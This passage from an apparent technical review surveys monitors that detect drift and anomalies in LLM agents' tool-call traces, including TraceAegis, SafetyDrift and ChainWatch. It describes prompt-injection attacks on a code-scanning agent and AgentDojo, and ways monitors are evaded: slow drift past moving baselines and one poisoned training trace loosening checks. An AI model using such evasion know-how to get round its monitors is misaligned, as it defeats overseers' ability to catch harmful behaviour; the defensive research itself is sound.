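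A common way to set the limit makes it too low for this comparison. The method splits the 500 approved runs into halves, measures the distance between the two averages, repeats this many times and takes the 95th percentile. The distance that arises by chance is roughly proportional to 1/n₁ + 1/n₂, where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of runs in the two averages. That sum is 0.008 for two halves of 250 and 0.012 for the real comparison of 500 runs with 100, so normal distances in use are about 50% larger than the ones that set the limit. With 128 numbers per run, the chance distance varies little around its average, so almost every normal window exceeds the limit. In the simulation, this method flagged normal high-risk agents about 90% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

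The fix is to set limits by simulating the comparison the detector will actually make. Narayanan and Nagaraj repeatedly drew one sample of 500 runs and another of 100 from the approved set, with replacement, and used the 95th percentile of the distance between the two samples' averages as the limit. With these limits, the detector flagged all seven agents with artificial drift and none of the ten normal agents.

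Halving can also make the limit too loose. The lowest-risk agents had only 50 approved runs, so halving compared 25 runs with 25, which is much noisier than the real comparison of 50 with 100. For one drifting agent, the halving method set the limit at 0.126 instead of about 0.052, and the agent got a mild flag when it should have got a severe one.

These results come from randomly generated numbers that stood in for real reasoning, and the artificial drift was large. The generated runs were also independent, whereas real runs from the same week often involve similar tasks. The averages of real runs would therefore vary more than this method assumes, and Narayanan and Nagaraj warn that the corrected limit could then be too tight.

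### How quickly agents change

The most specific figures on drift in LLM agents come from a simulation. In *Agent Drift*, Rath (2026) modelled 847 workflows in which several agents work together on business tasks. He used the first 20 interactions of each workflow as its baseline and scored later ones with a stability index that combines 12 measures. Three of these measures track how often the agents call each tool, in what order, and with what arguments. The index fell below 0.85 after a median of 73 interactions, and in half the workflows this happened between interactions 52 and 114. Task success was 87.3% in stable systems and 50.6% in drifting ones.

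These figures depend on the assumptions Rath built into the simulation, and don't show how quickly real agents drift. The measurement may also have affected the timing. The index uses a rolling window of 50 interactions, which isn't full until interaction 50. A quarter of the workflows crossed the threshold almost as soon as a full measurement was possible. Marín and Chaudhary nevertheless cite the median of 73 to support their claim that agents in real deployments can become unsafe within hundreds of operations.

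*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes drift detection in deployed systems as scarce. There is better evidence that the models underneath the agents change. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports hourly checks of 189 model services from ten providers over more than four months. The checks found suspected changes, but no independent record existed to confirm them. A small manual test in *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that different versions of Anthropic's Claude handled the same prompts differently. One wrote JavaScript when asked for Python, and others returned empty data because of security concerns. A database function written with Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, possibly because the provider had made an unannounced change.

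### Updating the baseline

If the operator never updates the baseline, every legitimate change sets off alarms. A new model version that reads 9 files per session instead of 5 would keep triggering the alert at 8. A moving average avoids this by shifting the baseline a little towards each new value:

new baseline = old baseline + a × (new value − old baseline).

A moving-average baseline with update weight a, between 0 and 1, also follows a slow, harmful change. Suppose the observed value rises by d every session, and let g be its gap from the baseline. Each update closes a fraction a of the gap, and the next rise adds d, so the new gap is (1 − a)g + d. The gap stops growing when g = (1 − a)g + d, which gives g = d/a.

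With a = 0.1 and a rise of 0.02 file reads per session, the gap settles at 0.2 reads. After 250 sessions the agent reads 10 files instead of 5, but the gap is still 0.2, far below a limit of three standard deviations. It is also below the allowance of 0.5 in the cumulative sum, so a sum that used this moving baseline as its mean would have no upward trend. A smaller weight makes the slow rise easier to detect but prolongs the alarms after a legitimate change:

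| Baseline | Gap under a rise of 0.02 per session | Time for a one-off jump of 4 reads to fall below the limit of 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moving, a = 0.1 | Settles at 0.2 | 3 sessions |
| Moving, a = 0.01 | Settles at 2 | 29 sessions |
| Frozen | Reaches 3 after 150 sessions | Never |

*Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) found the same trade-off in a simulation. Five agents questioned one another about 50 facts, ten of which changed over time, and a monitor reduced the group's answers to one number per step. With fixed limits based on steps 100 to 300, the monitor later raised repeated alarms, although the agents were only learning new facts. Most of those alarms disappeared when the limits were based on the latest 200 steps instead.

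Helm and colleagues then had one agent start misbehaving at step 400, giving a stock phrase instead of an answer up to 75% of the time. The moving limits caught the change when it happened over 10 steps. When it happened over 800 steps, the monitored number stayed mostly within the limits, while the other agents' accuracy slowly declined and then levelled off. Helm and colleagues prove that a slow enough attacker can evade this kind of moving baseline, and conjecture that every monitor must either flag legitimate learning or miss slow attacks.

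A moving window that also recalculates the standard deviation has a further weakness, because a steady rise widens the normal range. Once a rise of d per step fills a window of w steps, the window's mean lags the newest value by about dw/2, and the rise alone gives the window a standard deviation of about dw/√12. The newest value is therefore on average at most √3 (about 1.7) standard deviations above the mean, however steep the rise.

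An attacker can exploit these updates. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) studies the problem in industrial control systems, where an attacker who has compromised a sensor sends slightly false readings, waits for the detector to retrain on them, and then sends worse ones. The attacker wants the detector to accept a reading that it would have flagged at the start.

One precaution is to keep the original baseline and compare it with the current one from time to time. In the file-read example, this comparison shows a gap of 3 after 150 sessions, and a person can then decide whether the change was legitimate. Another is to replace the baseline only after a known change. When the model version changes, Narayanan and Nagaraj would suspend the agent, discard the old baseline and build a new one from fresh test runs, with people reviewing at least 10% of them. A high-risk agent needs at least 500 runs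 per model version. The alarm limits have to change too, because guarantees based on the old data may no longer hold after a break (*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models*, 2026).

This only works if the operator knows that something has changed, and providers may not announce changes. Richard and colleagues recommend running the agent repeatedly on the same task, with the model version, tools, settings and starting memory held fixed, to measure its normal variation. Repeating those runs every week could also help an operator narrow down the cause of an alarm. If the agent starts to behave differently on the fixed task, the model or a tool has probably changed. If its behaviour changes only in live sessions, the cause is more likely to be new users, new data, something in its stored memory or an attacker.

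## Hierarchical detectors: learning which tools depend on which

A hierarchical detector checks the order of an agent's steps, which a profile of counts doesn't record. It learns from past traces which tools depend on which. It puts the tools that start a task on the top level and the tools that rely on them on lower levels, then checks whether each new trace moves down the levels as past traces did.

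### Three meanings of "hierarchical"

Researchers also use the word "hierarchical" for two quite different designs. One is for groups of agents. *SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) represents several cooperating agents as a graph, with agents and tools as points and their messages and tool calls as links. The system checks for three kinds of problem: a final result that violates the user's request, a fault in a single agent or tool, and a harmful chain of steps that each look harmless. Language models judge the individual points and links. To find harmful chains, the system uses a library of attack paths that a language model drafts and security experts revise. He and colleagues decided against treating every unexpected path as a possible attack because it would cause too many false positives.

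They tested the system on an email assistant and on Magentic-One, a general-purpose group of agents from Microsoft. They report that it detected the attacks they constructed, but give no recall or false-positive rate. In the email assistant, the attacks followed the same routes as legitimate email, so the system had to check content to tell them apart. Later work also uses graphs of agents. *GUARDIAN* (Zhou, Wang and Yang, 2025) uses a graph that changes over time to trace how errors spread, and *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Pan, Liu and colleagues) uses a graph to find malicious agents.

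In the other design, the monitoring itself is hierarchical. Li and colleagues at Uber use "hierarchical analysis" to mean a check that takes little compute followed by one that takes more. A language model with a short prompt screens every event and passes on anything doubtful. A second model investigates those events, and can read a tool's source code, look up known attack methods and check company policy. Google Cloud applies the same principle in its three-layer product. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) applies it to individual tool calls, using a classifier that allows or blocks the clear cases and sends only ambiguous ones to the next layer.

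TraceAegis is the main system that learns which tools depend on which, something neither of the designs above does. Liu and colleagues built it and tested it on the clinic agent.

### How TraceAegis assigns levels

TraceAegis learns its levels from traces of normal sessions, with level 1 at the top:

1. Give each tool a starting level equal to its earliest position in any training trace.
2. Go through every trace. If a tool comes before another tool that is on a higher level, move it up to that level. If a tool is more than one level below the tool before it, move it up to close the gap.
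3. Whenever a tool moves up, recheck every trace that contains it.
4. Stop when no tool moves.

Tools only ever move up, and none can rise above level 1, so the procedure always ends.

In the clinic, tool A1 looks up symptom keywords, A2 recommends a department, B gives the orthopaedics checklist, C gives the ear, nose and throat checklist, and W saves a file. The checklists count as separate tools because each department has its own server. In this example, there are only two training sessions. In the first, a patient with ankle pain and a sore throat asks for a saved checklist, and the agent calls A1, A2, B, C and W. In the second, a patient has only a sore throat, and the agent calls A1, A2 and C.

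| Tool | Position in session 1 | Position in session 2 | Starting level | Final level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 3 | – | 3 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| W | 5 | – | 5 | 4 |

C starts on level 3 because it came third in the second session. This correctly places it on the same level as B, since neither checklist needs the other. Level 4 is then empty, so W moves up from level 5 to fill it. With only the first session, C would have stayed on level 4 and appeared to depend on B.

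The paper's formal definition of dominance contains a sign error. As printed, tool A dominates tool B if B runs as a consequence of A and L(B) = L(A) − 1, where L is the level. Level 1 is the top, so a tool one level further down has a higher number, and the formula should be L(B) = L(A) + 1. Under the printed version, A2 could depend on A1 only if A2 were on level 0. The published algorithm adds one, so the error seems confined to the formula.

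A more serious gap is that the definition requires one call to trigger another, while the algorithm looks only at the calls' positions. Suppose an agent always checks a calendar and then looks up a contact, although neither step needs the other. TraceAegis would put the contact lookup below the calendar and raise a false alarm the first time the agent reversed them. *AgentTrails* (2026) instead reconstructs dependences from evidence in the log, and reports structure that the raw sequence of calls doesn't reveal. However, there is not yet a benchmark with known correct dependences to measure how accurate such reconstructions are.

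### Splitting traces into execution units

Once the levels are fixed, TraceAegis cuts each trace into execution units, which are short paths down through the levels. It groups neighbouring calls on the same level, then forms every path that takes one call from each group. The trace A1, A2, B, C has three groups: A1, A2, and B with C. It becomes two units:

- A1-A2-B, a visit to orthopaedics
- A1-A2-C, a visit to ear, nose and throat.

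The trace A1, A2, C, B gives the same two units, so the detector accepts both orders even if it was trained on only one of them.

Splitting also greatly reduces the training data needed. With 18 departments, there are 306 ways to fetch two different checklists in order and 4,896 ways to fetch three. A detector that stored whole traces would need thousands of examples to cover them, and would flag every legitimate combination it hadn't seen. A detector that uses units has only 18 basic paths to learn, plus variants in which the agent saves a file.

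The structural check has two parts. First, the level numbers in a new trace must never decrease. If the agent fetches the orthopaedics checklist first and then calls A1 and A2, the levels run 3, 1, 2, and the trace fails. Second, every unit must have appeared in training. If the agent calls A1 and goes straight to B, the level numbers increase, but A1-B is a new unit, so the trace still fails. A session that uses a newly opened nineteenth department will also fail until someone retrains the detector.

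### Checking content with rules

TraceAegis uses a language model in three steps to check what the calls contain, which the structural check does not examine. The model first reads each unit from the training traces, with its arguments and responses, and writes a rule that names the behaviour and gives one set of conditions per tool call. In a simplified example from Liu and colleagues, the model writes the rule "knee pain leads to orthopaedics" from a session about knee pain, and "arm pain leads to orthopaedics" from another session.

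The model then merges all rules with the same tool sequence. The two examples become a single rule in which either knee pain or arm pain can lead to orthopaedics. The prompt for this step includes an instruction to keep conditions that appear in most instances and remove outliers. Applied literally, this would delete almost every symptom from the orthopaedics rule, since no single symptom is likely to occur in most sessions. The merged rule's usefulness therefore depends on how loosely the model applies the instruction.

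In the last step, the model compares each unit of a new trace with the matching rule, call by call. If a foot complaint leads to an ear, nose and throat checklist, the conditions don't match and TraceAegis flags the session. The comparison is deliberately lenient. Two sets of conditions match if at least one pair of items has a similar meaning, even if other items are extra or missing. An empty condition matches anything.

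The comparison has to be somewhat lenient because units from the same session share their early calls. When a patient has ankle pain and a sore throat, the orthopaedics unit also includes the sore throat, so a strict comparison would reject the unit. This leniency means that a unit can pass even if the agent ignored one of the patient's complaints.

Gateway logs also limit the detector because they leave out the patient's own words. If the agent misreads "foot pain" as "ear pain" at the start, every later call is consistent with the mistake, so the detector doesn't flag the session.

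### How one odd trace can loosen the check

New training data can erase relations between tools that Liu and colleagues' algorithm has already learned, although they claim that new data can add relations but never invalidate old ones. After training on the path A, B, tool A is on level 1 and B is on level 2. If the path B, A is then added, each tool has an earliest position of 1, so both end up on level 1 and the dependence of B on A is lost. This would happen even if a thousand sessions supported the dependence and only one contradicted it.

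Suppose the clinic's training data include one session in which the agent called A2 before A1. Both tools move to level 1, and the checklists move up to level 2. The normal trace A1, A2, B now splits into A1-B and A2-B. A later session that goes straight from the keyword lookup to the orthopaedics checklist now passes the structural check, which it would have failed before. A training session that skips A1 has the same effect, so even a harmless shortcut can stop the detector from learning a dependence.

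A training session that starts with a checklist does more damage. If the agent once called B, then A1, then A2, all three tools move to level 1, and B becomes a unit by itself. Fetching the orthopaedics checklist without a lookup then counts as normal. Every checklist that came before B in a training session also moves to level 1. In a clinic where patients with two complaints get their checklists in either order, that could soon include most departments' checklists. The content rules might still catch some of these sessions, but a rule for a one-call unit has no earlier calls to compare.

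An attacker would therefore need to get only one well-chosen session into the training data. An obvious protection is to ignore orders that occur very rarely, but TraceAegis sets no minimum number of occurrences. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) models which step follows which, and drops any transition that occurs only once in the training data unless it is the only way to continue from that step.

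Requiring a minimum number of training examples for each order would cause more false alarms, because rare orders are often legitimate. If an agent properly reverses two steps in one session out of 500, a set of 1,000 training sessions has a 14% chance of containing no example of the reversed order and a 27% chance of containing exactly one. With a minimum of two, the detector would then flag the reversed order in about 41% of cases instead of 14%.

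### Results on the benchmark

Liu and colleagues built a benchmark from two agents, the clinic agent and one that files purchase requests for a car manufacturer. The purchasing agent looks up which division handles an item, then the budget size, then the sourcing method, and then calls one of 48 submission tools. The benchmark has 1,300 normal traces and 300 abnormal ones for each agent. Half of the abnormal traces follow an unfamiliar path, caused by out-of-scope tasks or planted commands. The other half follow a familiar path with the wrong content, such as a psychiatry recommendation for back pain.

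The main measure is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

It is high only when both are high. Liu and colleagues ran TraceAegis with five language models and compared each with the same model judging traces on its own.

| Model | Clinic: precision | Recall | F1 | F1, model alone | Purchasing: precision | Recall | F1 | F1, model alone |
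| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.722 | 0.933 | 0.814 | 0.666 | 0.767 | 0.713 | 0.739 | 0.512 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.927 | 0.970 | 0.948 | 0.865 | 0.940 | 0.933 | 0.936 | 0.648 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.857 | 0.940 | 0.897 | 0.670 | 0.989 | 0.863 | 0.922 | 0.543 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.918 | 0.967 | 0.942 | 0.843 | 0.883 | 0.930 | 0.906 | 0.846 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.967 | 0.963 | 0.965 | 0.850 | 0.930 | 0.933 | 0.932 | 0.842 |

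TraceAegis has the higher F1 in all ten comparisons, mainly because it misses far fewer anomalies. On purchasing traces, for example, it raises GPT-OSS-120B's recall from 0.490 to 0.933. But precision on those traces falls for four of the five models, most for Gemma, from 0.981 to 0.767.

The reported accuracies are consistent with a test set of 300 normal and 300 abnormal traces, which would leave 1,000 normal traces for training. Precision would be much lower for an operator whose traces include a far smaller share of attacks.

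Results also vary by type of anomaly. The next table shows how many of the 150 abnormal traces of each type TraceAegis found.

| Model | Clinic: unfamiliar path | Clinic: wrong content | Purchasing: unfamiliar path | Purchasing: wrong content |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-27B | 143 | 137 | 150 | 64 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 142 | 149 | 150 | 130 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 140 | 142 | 150 | 109 |
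| Qwen3-235B | 142 | 148 | 150 | 129 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 141 | 148 | 150 | 130 |

The choice of model hardly affects the detection of unfamiliar paths, as one would expect if the structural check catches most of them. It matters much more for purchasing traces with the wrong content, where recall ranges from 43% with Gemma to 87% with GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3. In one such trace, the user tells the agent to send a supplier audit through the equipment division, even though an audit is a service.

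Liu and colleagues don't explain why these traces are harder. One possible reason is that a language model's training data already covers the fact that back pain isn't a psychiatric complaint, while only the rules describe how an invented company divides up its purchases. Used alone, all five models found fewer wrong-content traces in purchasing than in the clinic, which fits this explanation. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, found 120 in the clinic and 13 in purchasing.

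The comparison leaves out simpler detectors. The first type of abnormal trace is unfamiliar by construction, so a list of past traces might have caught nearly all of them, though with more false alarms on new combinations of departments. Session length may also help identify abnormal traces. In the clinic, normal traces average 4.7 calls, those with an unfamiliar path 3.4, and those with the wrong content 6.6. Without results for a list of past traces or a count of calls, it's hard to know how much of the performance comes from the hierarchy. The five models also date from 2024 and 2025, and a newer model might do better without a baseline.

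### Removing the hierarchy or the rules

Liu and colleagues reran TraceAegis with each main component removed. The full system's scores in this test match its scores on the clinic agent, so the test seems to cover only that agent.

| Version | F1 with GPT-OSS-120B | F1 with DeepSeek-V3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full system | 0.948 | 0.965 |
| Without the rules | 0.892 | 0.908 |
| Without the hierarchy | 0.499 | 0.756 |
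| Model alone | 0.865 | 0.850 |

Removing the hierarchy does by far the most damage. Without it, the language model has to write rules from whole traces, and when a session involves several complaints, the model mixes them together. In one example, it merged visits to gynaecology, gastroenterology and oncology into a single behaviour, and part of the rule omitted oncology.

Without the hierarchy, the system is also worse than the same model with no baseline. With GPT-OSS-120B, its accuracy is 42%, while random guessing would give about 50%. Rules written from uncut traces therefore mislead the model, and splitting the traces fixes that. The experiment doesn't show that a detector has to learn the levels automatically, because Liu and colleagues didn't test levels written by hand. The clinic agent has a fixed workflow, so a developer could probably write down the same three levels in a few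 minutes.

With GPT-OSS-120B, the version without rules found 92% of the abnormal traces, or 276 of 300. At most 150 of the traces it found had an unfamiliar path, so it must have caught at least 126 of the 150 with the wrong content. A purely structural check shouldn't catch these if their paths really were familiar. Either this version still used the language model to judge content, or many of these traces also differed in structure. Either way, the drop from 0.948 to 0.892 doesn't measure the full value of checking content.

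### The red-team test

Liu and colleagues also ran TraceAegis on the technology company's code-scanning agent, the one that testers attacked through a configuration file. The agent works in five stages: it gathers context, prepares it, analyses the code, checks the findings, and writes the report.

When the attack made the agent write its report too early, TraceAegis could detect this from the order alone, because the last two stages are on different levels. A second version of the attack kept the normal order but replaced a link to legitimate code with a script that opened an outside connection, and the agent ran the script. Only the rules on content can detect that a script has appeared where a link should be.

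TraceAegis found 132 of the 140 altered paths. Liu and colleagues call this an accuracy of 94.3%, but it is recall, because all 140 cases were anomalies. They don't report how many normal sessions the system flagged, and a detector that flagged every session would have found all 140. The cases also seem to come from only two kinds of attack.

In the same exercise, the system identified 14 malicious instructions in 1,087 tool responses. One was to run a "security check" that would have captured sensitive user data. Recall and precision can't be calculated from this result without the total number of planted instructions.

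### Agents without a fixed workflow

All the agents in these tests follow a set procedure. The clinic agent always looks up keywords before it asks for a recommendation. The purchasing agent moves down the company's structure, and only one route leads to each of its 48 submission tools. The code-scanning agent has some freedom in choosing its sources, but its stages come in a fixed order. There are so few possible units that 1,000 training sessions easily cover them.

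Many agents don't work like this. Cho and colleagues describe coding agents that cycle between searching, editing and running code, and the level algorithm fails on such loops. In the trace search, edit, search, execute, search is on level 1 because it comes first. Edit comes before the second search, so it moves up to level 1 too, and execute is on level 2. If the agent searches again after executing, execute also moves to level 1. All three tools are then on the same level, every unit is a single call, and the structural check only tests whether the detector has seen each tool before.

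Loops and optional steps make the detector miss anomalies, but a wide choice of paths can make it flag normal work, even in agents that don't loop. If an agent's work has four levels with ten tools on each, there are 10,000 possible units, and normal sessions will keep producing new ones. Other methods have similar difficulties. According to Cho and colleagues, standard tools for reconstructing business workflows from event logs tend to produce models of agents that allow steps in almost any order, and these tools do best on constrained workflows. *Enforcing Benign Trajectories* (Dang, 2026) describes a method that learns permitted tool sequences and parameter limits from normal records, and explicitly restricts it to agents with structured workflows.

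The best direct evidence comes from *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which is a different system from Agent-Sentry. The paper tested TraceAegis as a live defence on AgentDojo, the benchmark of planted instructions, which has four groups of varied tasks. With three different models driving the agent, TraceAegis flagged between 34% and 36% of normal runs, compared with about 3% implied by its best clinic result. It stopped most attacks, with 1.9% to 2.8% succeeding on average. Zhang and colleagues attribute the false alarms to uncommon branches, optional tool calls and differences in how models plan.

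Most of the attacks that got through imitated instructions about how to use the tools, so the tool names, arguments and overall order can still look valid. Zhang and colleagues also describe an attack that didn't change the tool calls. A user asked for help choosing hotels in Paris and London, and the agent searched, compared prices and calculated the cost as expected. A planted review changed only the hotel it recommended in its final message, so the session's levels and execution units were normal.

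The 34% to 36% false-positive rates warrant some caution because Zhang and colleagues were comparing TraceAegis with their own system, for which they report rates of 2% to 5%. The result also depends on how much normal data TraceAegis learned from, since a detector that has seen each task only a few times will flag more of its legitimate variations. Liu and colleagues designed TraceAegis mainly to examine finished traces, where a false alarm takes up some of an analyst's time, whereas in a live defence it can interrupt a user's task.

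New agents and tools make the problem worse. The developer of *agentnorm*, an open-source monitoring library, tested its detectors on a real agent that was missing from their training data. The check for unfamiliar tools flagged every normal run, because every tool was new to it. The developer fixed this by using data from other agents, but the test covered only tens of runs at one deployment. TraceAegis can't easily use other agents' data, because a tool's level depends on the workflow around it.

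An operator can fairly easily test whether an agent suits this kind of detector by learning the levels from most of its past traces and running the structural check on the rest. If the check flags many of those normal sessions, the agent's work is too varied. If it flags almost none, the operator should also check how many levels are left, because a detector with every tool on level 1 will accept the tools in any order.

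## Sequence detectors: learning which step follows which

A sequence detector learns from past traces how likely each step is to follow the steps before it, and flags traces that contain unlikely steps. TraceAegis, the hierarchical detector built by Liu and colleagues, fails when an agent loops between searching, editing and running code. A sequence detector can handle these loops because it doesn't assign tools to levels.

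### Scoring a trace with transition probabilities

The simplest sequence detector is a table of transition probabilities, called a Markov chain. To build one, an operator counts how often each step follows another in normal traces, then divides each count by the number of times the earlier step occurs. The table below describes an invented coding agent. After an edit, for example, the agent runs the code 68% of the time and ends the session 2% of the time.

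| Current step | Search next | Edit next | Run next | End next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Search | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Edit | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Run | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |

To score a trace, the detector adds up the logarithms of its transition probabilities:

score = Σ log₂ P(next step | current step).

If the agent searches, edits, runs the code and stops, the probabilities are 0.90, 0.50, 0.68 and 0.40, and the score is −3.0. If it stops after the edit without running the code, the score is −6.8.

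| Session | Score | Score per transition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search, edit, run | −3.0 | −0.8 |
| Search, edit | −6.8 | −2.3 |
| Search, search, edit, run, edit, run, edit, run | −8.1 | −0.9 |

The third session is ordinary work, but it has the lowest total because every extra step lowers the total. Dividing by the number of transitions fixes this, but it can hide a single odd step in a long session. If an agent makes 29 ordinary transitions with an average score of −0.9 and then stops straight after an edit, which scores −5.6, the session's average falls only to about −1.1. An operator could instead score each session by its lowest-scoring transition, although a long normal session is more likely to include a rare one.

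A transition that never occurs in the training data gets a probability of zero and a score of minus infinity. The agent in the table never runs code twice in a row, so a single repeated test would get this score. The usual fix is to add one to every transition count. If the agent had run code 100 times in training, the repeated test would then get a probability of 1 in 104 and a score of −6.7.

The rows for rarely used tools are also unreliable. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026), which builds a table like this from agents' tool calls, leaves out any starting state with fewer than 20 visits. Even with 20 visits, a transition that normally occurs 10% of the time has a 12% chance of never appearing.

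The main weakness of this kind of chain is that it predicts the next step from the current one alone. Suppose an agent often reads public figures, formats them and emails them to customers. It also often reads salaries, formats them and saves them to a file. If it reads salaries, formats them and emails them to a customer, every transition is common, so the session gets a good score. A table based on the last two steps would catch the leak, but it needs much more data. With ten tools, there are 100 possible transitions when the table uses one previous step, 1,000 when it uses two and 10,000 when it uses three.

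### Predicting a violation from the current state

Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SAFETYDRIFT*, keep the one-step table but build the agent's history into its states. After every step, their monitor records three things:

- the most sensitive data the agent has read so far, on a five-point scale from none to credentials
- the most powerful capability it has used so far: reading, writing files, running code or using the network
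- whether its latest action is fully reversible, partly reversible or irreversible.

Twelve rules assign each of the 60 possible combinations to one of five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical and violated. An agent that reads sensitive customer emails moves to mild, and stays there if it saves a summary to a file it can delete. If it then emails the summary outside the company, it moves to violated, because it has combined sensitive data, network use and an irreversible action. It stays at that level permanently because the email can't be unsent.

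These states don't record the order of events. An agent that looks something up on the web, reads a customer record, then permanently deletes a temporary file has the same combination as one that emails the record to a stranger, so both violate the rules.

Dhodapkar and Pishori estimated the table from 285 traces:

| Current level | Safe next | Mild next | Elevated next | Critical next | Violated next |
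| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.14 | – | – |
| Mild | – | 0.74 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Elevated | – | – | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Critical | – | – | – | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| Violated | – | – | – | – | 1.00 |

The chance of a violation within a given number of steps follows from this table. Let V_h(i) be the chance of reaching a violation within h steps from level i. Then

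V_h(i) = Σ_j P(i, j) × V_(h−1)(j),

where P(i, j) is the table's probability of moving from level i to level j, and V is always 1 for the violated level. From mild, the chance within one step is 13%. Within two steps it is 0.74 × 13% + 0.13 × 7% + 13%, or 23.5%, and within five it is about 46%.

The critical level is supposed to be worse than the mild level, but its chance of a violation within five steps is lower, at about 30%. This is because the table combines different kinds of task. Mild states are common in communication tasks, where every trace ended in a violation, while critical states occur in all kinds of task. Dhodapkar and Pishori therefore fitted a separate table for each of four task types.

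| Task type | Traces | Traces with a violation | Chance of a violation within five steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research and communication | 100 | 100 | 85% from mild, 97% from elevated |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 | 56–67% |
| System administration | 90 | 4 | Below 5% |
| Code debugging | 67 | 2 | Below 5% |

An agent running on Claude Sonnet produced the 357 traces by working through 40 invented tasks in a simulated environment, taking about eight steps per trace. The monitor raises an alarm when the five-step chance passes a threshold. Dhodapkar and Pishori tested it on 72 traces, 38 of them with violations. They compared it with a monitor that flags risky tools, such as email, and with a language model that judges each step, either alone or with the three most recent actions.

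| Monitor | Violating traces detected | Safe traces flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keyword monitor | 44.7% | 55.9% |
| Language model, one step at a time | 52.6% | 38.2% |
| Language model with three recent actions | 57.9% | 47.1% |
| SafetyDrift | 94.7% | 11.8% |

SafetyDrift raised alarms 3.7 steps before the violation on average. Looking up a probability takes less than 0.01 milliseconds, compared with about 600 milliseconds for the language model. The lookup time doesn't include all of the monitor's work, though. The rules classify only 85% of steps, and the monitor needs a language model for the rest.

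Task type alone may explain SafetyDrift's good result. Across all 357 traces, a monitor that flagged every communication and data-handling task without looking at the steps would catch 180 of 186 violations (96.8%) and flag 20 of 171 safe traces (11.7%). Those rates are almost identical to SafetyDrift's. The test therefore gives little evidence that the sequence of steps helps predict which sessions will go wrong, though the sequence may help decide when to step in.

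A related test supports the same conclusion. A table that used the last two risk levels predicted the next level correctly in 81.6% of cases instead of 75.3%, but the monitor's detection and false-positive rates didn't change.

The comparison also favours SafetyDrift because the rules that define its states also define what counts as a violation. These rules don't depend on an email's content, so an agent that removes all personal details before sending a summary still counts as committing a violation. A language model that correctly judged the email to be harmless would score lower for it. The keyword monitor is at a disadvantage too, because it can react only when the agent uses a risky tool, which is often too late to count.

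Dhodapkar and Pishori also conclude that every unsupervised agent will eventually violate safety. This follows from how they built the chain, in which every level has some route to a violation, no violation can end, and no state represents a finished task. They accept that real agents finish and stop, so the chance of a violation within a limited number of steps matters more.

SafetyDrift estimates danger, whereas a baseline measures how unusual behaviour is. All 100 communication traces ended in what the rules call a violation, so a detector that learned normal behaviour from them would treat the violation as normal. SafetyDrift avoids this by using labelled violations, but an operator copying the method would need them too.

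### Inferring stages that the record doesn't show

In a hidden Markov model, the record doesn't include the states, so the detector has to infer them. The model has one set of probabilities for moving between hidden states and another for what each state produces. The detector uses both to find the most likely series of states behind a trace.

*ChainWatch* (Narayan, Jyoti and Singh, 2026) proposes a model of this kind with six hidden states, one for each stage of an attack: reconnaissance, building trust, injection, escalation, moving to other systems, and stealing data. The detector would turn every tool call into 20 numbers that describe the type of tool, the sensitivity of its arguments, the flow of data between servers, timing, and warning signs in the response. Five rules would then check the inferred stages over the last ten calls.

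In one of their examples, an agent in a bank checks a balance, lists payees, adds a new payee and transfers money. ChainWatch would assign these calls to stages 1, 2, 4 and 6. The jump from stage 2 to stage 4 would trigger a warning, and the transfer would trigger a critical alert.

A customer paying a new plumber would produce the same four calls. The model has no hidden state for normal work, so it has to assign every call to some stage of an attack. Narayan and colleagues call ChainWatch a design specification, and they haven't estimated its probabilities from real traces or measured its error rates. They expect that one rule, which flags sensitive data moving between servers, could also flag legitimate business workflows.

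### Why averaging the steps failed

Transition tables need a short list of possible steps, but agents' arguments are mostly free text. Neural detectors handle free text with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Steps with similar meanings get similar lists, so a detector can compare steps it has never seen.

Advani (2026), in *Trajectory Guard*, first tried the easiest method, which is to average the embeddings of all the steps in a trace and look for unusual averages. He tested three standard anomaly detectors on 1,000 good traces and 836 bad ones:

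| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Isolation forest | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.53 |

Flagging every trace would give an F1 of 0.63 on this test, and two of the three did worse than that. Advani's explanation is that averaging dilutes the anomaly. If one step in ten is wrong, the average moves only a tenth of the distance from the right step to the wrong one. Averaging also discards order, so editing then testing gives the same result as testing then editing.

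Averaging doesn't always remove the useful information, though. In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) also combined each session's embeddings into one list, but trained classifiers on labelled attacks. Ensembles of decision trees reached an AUROC of 0.975, compared with 0.917 for neural networks that kept the links between calls. Advani's three detectors had no labelled examples, and his anomalies usually affected only a few steps.

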